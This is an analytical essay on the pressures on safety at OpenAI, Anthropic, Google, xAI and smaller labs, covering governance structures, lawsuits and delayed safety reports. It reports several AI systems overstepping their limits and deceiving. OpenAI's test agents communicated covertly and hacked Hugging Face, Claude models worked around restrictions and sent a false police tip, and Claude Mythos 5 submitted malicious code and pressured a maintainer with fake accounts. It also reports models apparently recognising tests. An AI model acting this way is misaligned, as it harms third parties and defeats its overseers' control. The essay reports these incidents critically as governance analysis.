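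Because the verdict rested on timing, no court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors when it took on investors in 2019 or when it abolished the caps in 2025. An appeal would have to overturn the finding about timing before any court reached that question. OpenAI cannot fairly cite the verdict as proof that it kept to its mission.

The case also showed how few people can enforce a charity's mission. Musk had given tens of millions of dollars and could afford years of litigation, but he lost because he waited too long to sue. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general, who in 2025 kept the nonprofit in control but let OpenAI abolish the profit caps.

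### The safety team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to research how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise was narrower than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, that amount would be 2% of the total.

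Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Altman replied that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

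The promise is one of the clearest tests of OpenAI's priorities, since chips that are training a product can't be used for safety research at the same time. No outsider could have made OpenAI keep the promise. The company announced the figure voluntarily, published no account of how much the team received, and could disband the team when it chose.

The same month, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements. The equity that let OpenAI compete with Google for staff had also given it a way to pressure them not to criticize it, which a nonprofit with no shares to give would not have had.

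More safety staff left in 2026. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The number of resignations proves little, because people leave companies for many reasons and OpenAI has grown enormously. Leike's and Robinson's statements carry more weight because both had seen from the inside how the company made decisions.

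### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, since nobody had told them to do this. It was measuring their hacking skills in what it thought were sealed environments. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. They stole internal credentials, copied private code and, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), gained access to five customer datasets.

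Not For Private Gain has pieced together what OpenAI knew beforehand, mostly from the company's own reports:

- The agents began using an improvised message board on May 12. One of OpenAI's teams noticed it that month but did not understand its significance.
- On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, wiping the message board in the process, and restarted the tests on July 7.
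- The agents found another way to communicate within days and then attacked Hugging Face.
- OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

OpenAI has a system that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not use it on these tests. Running it would have taken far less than the 20% of computing power that the company promised in 2023.

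This sequence is clearer evidence of carelessness than of greed. OpenAI restarted the tests after three days, which either a company in a race or a team that did not understand what it had seen might do. No public document shows anyone weighing revenue against a longer stop. It is also not known whether Kolter's committee heard about the earlier warnings. If it did not, its power to halt a release did not help, because the harm came from a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

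In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. This is partly true, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026. But OpenAI had the earliest warning, and its agents found previously unknown flaws in their containment, whereas in the Anthropic and Meta cases a contractor had mistakenly left the test environment open to the internet.

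### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the company and the foundation on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ignored warnings that made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has yet tested these claims.

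Pusateri replied that the suit singles OpenAI out. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. OpenAI has told the public a great deal about this attack, and much of the case against it rests on its own reports. A company that expects a lawsuit after each disclosure may disclose less. But if Bonta can prove the gap between 80 and 27, it suggests that OpenAI was already choosing what to reveal.

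The financial penalty may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 violations by both would cost them $400,000 in total. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order, which would probably matter more. The claims that Xinhua describes rest on consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws that apply to any business. Thirteen months after accepting the foundation as the guardian of OpenAI's mission, Bonta was suing both the foundation and the company it was supposed to oversee.

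### The August pause and the delayed share listing

OpenAI paused a large training run in August 2026, but the pause was short and partial. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack.

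OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also held back its largest planned run while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after the announcement, and has since released Astra.

Even a short pause gives close rivals time to catch up, and OpenAI paused although no law or agreement required it to. That counts against the claim that competition leaves a company no room to be careful. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company, when it also had reputational and legal reasons to stop. Pausing in early July, when the agents crashed the server, would have been better evidence that it puts safety first, and might have prevented the attack.

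Altman has also cited safety to explain why OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. In September he ruled out a listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Weak investor demand may have contributed to the delay too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but too few investors were interested.

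A stock market listing would bring in shareholders who never signed the 2019 papers accepting that they might lose everything for the sake of the mission. The foundation could still appoint the company's directors as long as it kept its Class N shares. Under the agreement with California, the foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares, and nearly all of its members also sat on the company's board in September.

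## Have Anthropic and later safety-focused labs escaped the same pressure?

Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had led research and his sister Daniela had overseen safety and policy. When OpenAI announced Dario's departure in December 2020, it said he and several colleagues were planning a project that "will probably focus less on product development and more on research". Anthropic started in 2021. On November 19, 2026, its shares opened 34% above their offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

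The founders worried mainly about misuse and loss of control, and thought OpenAI was handling those dangers badly. But they soon needed the same chips and the same kind of funding as OpenAI.

### Why they left

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that building GPT-2 and GPT-3 had convinced a group inside OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale alone would not make them safe, so somebody also had to work on alignment. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people were wrong to attribute his departure from OpenAI to its deal with Microsoft or a dislike of commerce, since he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said the dispute was over how to develop and commercialize AI, and he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision than to argue with someone else's. In 2025 he more bluntly told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a lab's leaders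 need sincere motives, and that anyone who works for a dishonest leader is contributing to something bad.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, Karen Hao accepts that the two sides disagreed about safety but argues that they were also fighting over power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. Both explanations can be true, since a person who thinks AI is dangerous and distrusts the people building it will want to be in charge. Musk and Altman had reasoned the same way about Google in 2015.

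### The bet on being at the frontier

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some of the worst dangers may appear only in very capable models. Nobody can study how a model deceives its overseers, for example, until a model can deceive them. On this reasoning, a safety lab needs frontier models, which cost billions of dollars, so it needs customers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that the company can start a race to the top only if it is a serious competitor, technically and commercially.

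One objection is that a serious competitor also speeds up the race. Anthropic used the race to raise money. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that Anthropic had predicted in its pitch to investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors who believed this would want Anthropic to move quickly.

The company's ambitions also seem to have grown. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not release a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier. Anthropic never published such a promise. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which it said outperformed OpenAI's best model on many tests.

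The argument that safety research requires building frontier models is weaker than it was in 2021. Evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, now study frontier models without building any, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. But they have that access only because Anthropic agreed to it, and outsiders cannot retrain a model to see whether a new safety method works, as a lab that builds its own models can.

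As for influence, Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed with their own. Anthropic has since weakened its promise to pause. It has also given safety researchers another place to work. Jan Leike, who complained that OpenAI had given his team too little computing power, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning.

### Who sits on the trust, and whom it appoints

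Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, to protect its mission from shareholders. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. The trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees serving in late October, when one seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of the four became known for work in AI safety. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who has since left. In September 2026 he joined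 the OpenAI Foundation's board. He and Zico Kolter are the only Foundation directors without a vote on the company's board. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. It gained this power in stages, beginning with one seat out of five, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains. The founders control the other three seats through a special share, one of five classes of stock that Anthropic describes in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

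| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
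| T | The trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

For more than four months in 2026, the trust went without the board majority it had the power to appoint. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), found that the trust had still not replaced him by October 7. That left the board with three trust directors and three elected by shareholders. Under the company's rules at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

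### What the trustees could do about a dangerous model

If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, they could not forbid it. Popular AI points out that Anthropic tells investors the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could share their worries with the four directors they had chosen. If those directors still backed the release, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could outvote the other three to delay the release or even dismiss Amodei.

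All of this takes time, and the trustees would need to hear about the model before its release. According to loops, the company must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary product launch may not be one of them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a stronger power, to block important decisions, but Anthropic has not disclosed the terms. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a risky model.

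OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on this point because its foundation's safety committee can halt a release without first replacing anyone. But Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business, since most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

### How others can overrule the trust

Anthropic deliberately made the trust reversible. It explained in 2023 that few people get an experimental structure right the first time, so large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) describes an academic paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's and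 identifies one key difference, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the arrangement.

Outsiders have struggled to check how large the supermajority must be. Before the listing, loops searched the company's certificate of incorporation and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. The mechanism was presumably in the trust agreement, which was private. After reading the October share-sale filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

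The trust is therefore well protected from outside investors. Amazon and Google, which have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, have no ordinary votes, and public shareholders will lose any general vote in which the founders agree. If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share follows the public's votes. If the number of founders stays below three for 90 days, that share disappears and the trust will be the most powerful body in the company.

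Until then, the trust is much less independent of the founders, who helped choose its first trustees. Frazier said their involvement might preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic also uses an exemption for controlled companies to seat Daniela Amodei on the board committee that handles nominations and governance, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

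The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price of $83. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge greatly reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but they may still want the price to rise so that they have more to give away.

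Even fully independent trustees could face the kind of staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's employees own stock, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a listing could let them sell it. If the trust dismissed a popular chief executive just before a share sale that would make employees rich, many of them might threaten to leave.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

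Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic bought on short contracts. Anthropic chose to buy it rather than serve fewer customers or train more slowly.

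Anthropic's longer-term spending commitments are much larger. In its November 2 filing, the company disclosed $895 billion of them, mostly for computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that a later version of the prospectus raised the figure to $900.9 billion.

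Anthropic could still afford a short pause, which would hurt the company but not threaten its survival. If holding back a model for three months kept quarterly revenue at $17 billion, when it would otherwise have grown by another 47%, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in sales. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand in October, and its listing then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

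A long pause would be different. Shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but even if the company kept every dollar from the share sale, its cash would cover less than a quarter of what it has promised suppliers. It can earn the rest only by selling much more AI. OpenAI tied itself to Microsoft's computing services in much the same way.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic warns investors that its directors must balance profit against the mission, and that ordinary shareholders generally cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), a warning few companies have given when trying to sell shares.

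Elsewhere, Anthropic presents safety and profit as supporting each other. An earlier draft of the filing praised a culture in which frontier capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That is often true, since businesses want models that follow instructions. But the statement gives investors little idea of what the company would do when safety and profit conflict.

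According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei wants governments to slow this same step. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. This position is coherent, because one careful lab that falls behind may achieve nothing, but it also means that competition sets Anthropic's pace rather than the trust.

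*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is a little unfair to Anthropic, because securities law requires companies to warn the people who buy their shares. But nothing requires companies to give an equally thorough account to people who bear the risk without owning stock.

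Experts interviewed by the Associated Press thought Anthropic had left itself wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. In the AP story, published by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". According to the article, Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. Anthropic's promise is firmer than Google's was because it is in the company's charter, but only stockholders can sue over how the directors keep it.

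Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. The shares were worth $70 billion at the offer price. The gift is generous, but it distributes the gains from AI rather than making the technology safer. Its value also rises with Anthropic's share price.

### Holding back Claude in 2022

The best evidence of Anthropic's restraint comes from before it had customers. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to *Core Views on AI Safety*, used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the model was no longer as far ahead of what the public could use.

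Anthropic probably lost a large part of the consumer market through this decision, which no law or contract required. But the same choice would be much harder now than it was in 2022, when the company had no revenue to protect and no public shareholders expecting growth, and nobody yet knew how popular a chatbot would be.

It also did not slow the race. Sebastian Mallaby writes in his biography of Demis Hassabis that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If he is right, Anthropic's existence sped OpenAI up even while Anthropic was holding back.

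In 2026 Anthropic sells its most capable model to everyone as Claude Fable, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organizations in those fields can apply for approval to use a version called Claude Mythos. This form of restraint protects the public against some misuse, and it is cheaper because Anthropic gives up little revenue.

### Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

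The incidents were small losses of control. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which made its testing harder. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A more serious incident happened in July, when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may be due to the models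 recognizing the test.

The disclosures count in Anthropic's favor, because outsiders would probably never have learned of some of these incidents otherwise. Anthropic may have had reasons besides conscience, since it was weeks away from selling shares, when hiding bad news can lead to expensive lawsuits. The incidents show that a lab founded for safety has trouble controlling its models too.

### Staff who left, and Bengio's advice to the rest

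Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon also resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

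Some of those who stayed are nearly as worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He and Coxon seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether a responsible person can help build the technology. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

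Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sided with Coxon the next month in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). His advice contradicts Anthropic's founding bet that careful people do more good by building powerful AI than by leaving it to others. If all the careful people left, the labs would lose skilled researchers and some of their respectability, but less cautious people might take over the safety work. The labs would also have less reason to fear resignations once the people most likely to resign had gone. But if Coxon is right that every leading lab is irresponsible, moving from one to another, as Leike did, only changes which lab benefits.

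### Safe Superintelligence and LawZero

Bengio also runs one of the alternatives, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, including the early DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn. In January 2026 it named a board that includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari. LawZero is working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that answers questions and makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Developers could use it to check an AI agent's actions before they are carried out. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

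LawZero has escaped commercial pressure more completely than Anthropic because it has no investors and no product to rush out. But it has far less money than Anthropic, which takes in $30 million about every four hours. Bengio has said that a guard needs to be at least as capable as the agent it watches, and building one may require the kind of computing power that OpenAI's founders could not buy with donations. LawZero also depends on the companies it is trying to restrain to voluntarily use what it builds.

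Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They promised to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing until it was finished, so that short-term commercial pressure would not affect their work. The company still took money from investors, who had put in about $3 billion by April 2025 and valued it at $32 billion.

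The plan removes pressure from customers and the temptation to release a model early to raise this quarter's sales. The company still has rivals, and investors who will be paid only if it succeeds. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, hired Gross. A lab without products also has no customers to find its mistakes. Sutskever has come to doubt the plan to work in private until the end. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do and prepare for it.

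### xAI, Musk's second attempt

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training its most powerful models for six months. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

Safety researchers at other labs criticized xAI in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4, then its best model, without the usual report on safety tests. That December, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk has helped to fund, gave xAI a D in its AI Safety Index and gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a C+. No company scored above a D on preventing loss of control.

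xAI's failures also harmed people directly. Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X had Grok undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature after governments in several countries protested.

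Pressure from investors cannot explain this record, because Musk controlled xAI from the start and has about 82% of the votes in SpaceX, its current owner. He had warned about AI for a decade and had the power to make his company as careful as he liked. Anthropic's structure carries a similar risk, since the votes that protect its founders from shareholders would also protect them if they became careless. Anthropic now reportedly rents computing power from SpaceX, so some of what customers pay for Claude helps support the company that makes Grok.

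## How has Google weighed safety against speed since ChatGPT?

Raising the money for frontier AI changed OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google already had it. Its parent, Alphabet, took in more than $280 billion in 2022, about $162 billion of it from search advertising. Google also had the technology, since eight of its employees had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. It could afford to keep a chatbot in the laboratory for years, and did so until OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

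### Why Google kept LaMDA to itself

Google's employees were playing with an internal chatbot called Meena years before the public had anything like it, according to NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026). Google described Meena in a paper in January 2020 and announced its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Google released neither, apart from some small demonstrations of LaMDA in 2022.

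Google's managers cited reputation and accuracy as reasons for holding back its chatbots. Two of the engineers who built them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let outside researchers try them and to add them to Google's voice assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives refused because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. According to CNBC, Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, answered that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation far more than a start-up's.

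Search revenue was an obvious reason, though nobody at Google gave it. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves the user little reason to click on the advertisements that appear alongside search results. NPR applies the business scholar Clayton Christensen's theory of the innovator's dilemma, in which a successful company hesitates to sell a new technology that would undercut its existing profits, and so lets others sell it first. In Christensen's account, the company may do this without deliberately protecting its profits, because its managers may be so used to asking what will help the main business that they miss the technology's other uses.

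The worries about safety had some basis. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Parents later sued Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had used it. They also sued Google, which had rehired the two engineers in 2024. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

But Google did not always welcome caution from its own staff. In December 2020 it parted with Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

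### Code red and Bard

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. Pichai asked the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, and they reviewed its AI plans with executives in several meetings. In a presentation the newspaper described in January 2023, Google proposed a fast track for reviewing the fairness of AI products and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would take in releasing them.

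Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6. An advertisement showed a Bard answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors can punish an error that anyone can look up, but few of them would notice if a company skipped a test for dangerous capabilities.

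Google gave the public access to Bard on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Bloomberg reported the next month that employees who tried it beforehand had begged the company to wait. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's reviews of AI products, overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added risks to the team's assessment and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment with warnings to users.

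Bard is the best evidence that competition changed Google's decisions, because it ran on a lighter version of LaMDA, a model Google had kept in the laboratory. Google had improved the model since 2021 and added safeguards, but its testers were still finding the kinds of faults that had held LaMDA back. The main change was that a rival had released a chatbot first. However, these faults posed everyday harms to users, and Bard was too weak to help much with a serious cyberattack, so its release is poor evidence of how Google would treat a more dangerous model.

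In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. At about that time Demis Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on Google's lawn. DeepMind had spent years doing research at some distance from Google's products. After the merger, its leaders were responsible for building Gemini, the model that Google's answer to ChatGPT depended on.

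### What Brin and Page have done since

Brin returned to work, and by July 2023 he was in the office three or four days a week helping to build Gemini, according to the Wall Street Journal. In February 2025 he sent the Gemini staff a memo, which the New York Times and The Verge obtained. He wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot", called 60 hours a week the sweet spot of productivity and recommended coming in at least every weekday. He also said Google could not "keep building nanny products" overrun with filters and should trust its users.

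Removing filters does not necessarily make a product more dangerous, since some filters stop a chatbot from answering harmless questions and others fail in embarrassing ways. A year earlier, Google had suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers, a failure Brin blamed on insufficient testing. But in his memo Brin did not explain how to tell a needless filter from a useful one, and he was urging staff to hurry. Although Google did not make the 60-hour week a rule, an engineer who wants another month of tests has to consider the wishes of a founder with a quarter of the company's votes.

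Page has had little visible role in Google's AI work since he gave up his executive post in 2019, apart from the meetings during the code red. He remains a director, and The Information reported in 2025 that he was building a start-up that uses AI in manufacturing. He has said almost nothing in public about the safety of Google's models.

Page's votes still matter. He and Brin together hold a majority, though neither does alone. A shareholder proposal on AI safety needs the support of at least one of them to pass, and either could pass one over the other's objection if the remaining shareholders voted with him. Page could therefore restrain Google without returning to work, but there is no sign that he has tried.

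### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it beat its rivals on standard tests "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

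| Date in 2025 | What Google made public | Days after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 25 | The model, without a safety document | 0 |
| April 16 | A short model card | 22 |
| April 28 | A 17-page version with results of specific tests | 34 |
| June 17 | The full technical report | 84 |
| August 29 | The names of three outside testers, and confirmation that a British government institute had received the model | 157 |

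Google first defended itself by calling the model "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, said in April that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it used experimental releases to collect feedback before the proper launch, when it would publish the model card. By then, TIME reports, Google had offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap". When a model has that many potential users, calling it experimental makes no difference to anyone it harms.

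Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first card "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he suggests that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had finished them and adopted a policy of holding back the results. Google called the charge that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the company will publish one detailed technical report for each family of models once the family is generally available. The report for this family, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated June 17, when Gemini 2.5 Pro left preview.

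Google was following its own rule, but the rule let it put off publishing the promised details about a model for as long as it called that model a preview.

On August 29 some 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to disclose which outside bodies test each model and when. PauseAI UK opposes the race to build more powerful AI, and its volunteers had emailed politicians asking them to sign. Its director told TIME that the group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind is based in London.

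Google answered that it was keeping its promises and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It then told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release. The institute's checks therefore could not have informed Google's decision to release the model.

The Seoul promises were loosely worded, and Google may have kept some of them. Companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so testing by the institute after deployment did not necessarily break the agreement. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing risks. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes its strongest case on this point, because Google declined to answer when reporters asked directly in April, then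 answered under pressure almost five months later. The agreement's exception for sensitive commercial information could hardly cover the fact that a government had tested the model.

The delay caused no known harm. In the April 28 update, Google reported that the model had become significantly better at hacking and in some other areas, but not yet dangerously so. Google's rivals were no better. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had also published its report on an earlier product, Deep Research, 22 days late, as late as Google's first card. These lapses make Google's conduct look less unusual, but they also fit Bankston's worry that the companies were lowering the standard together.

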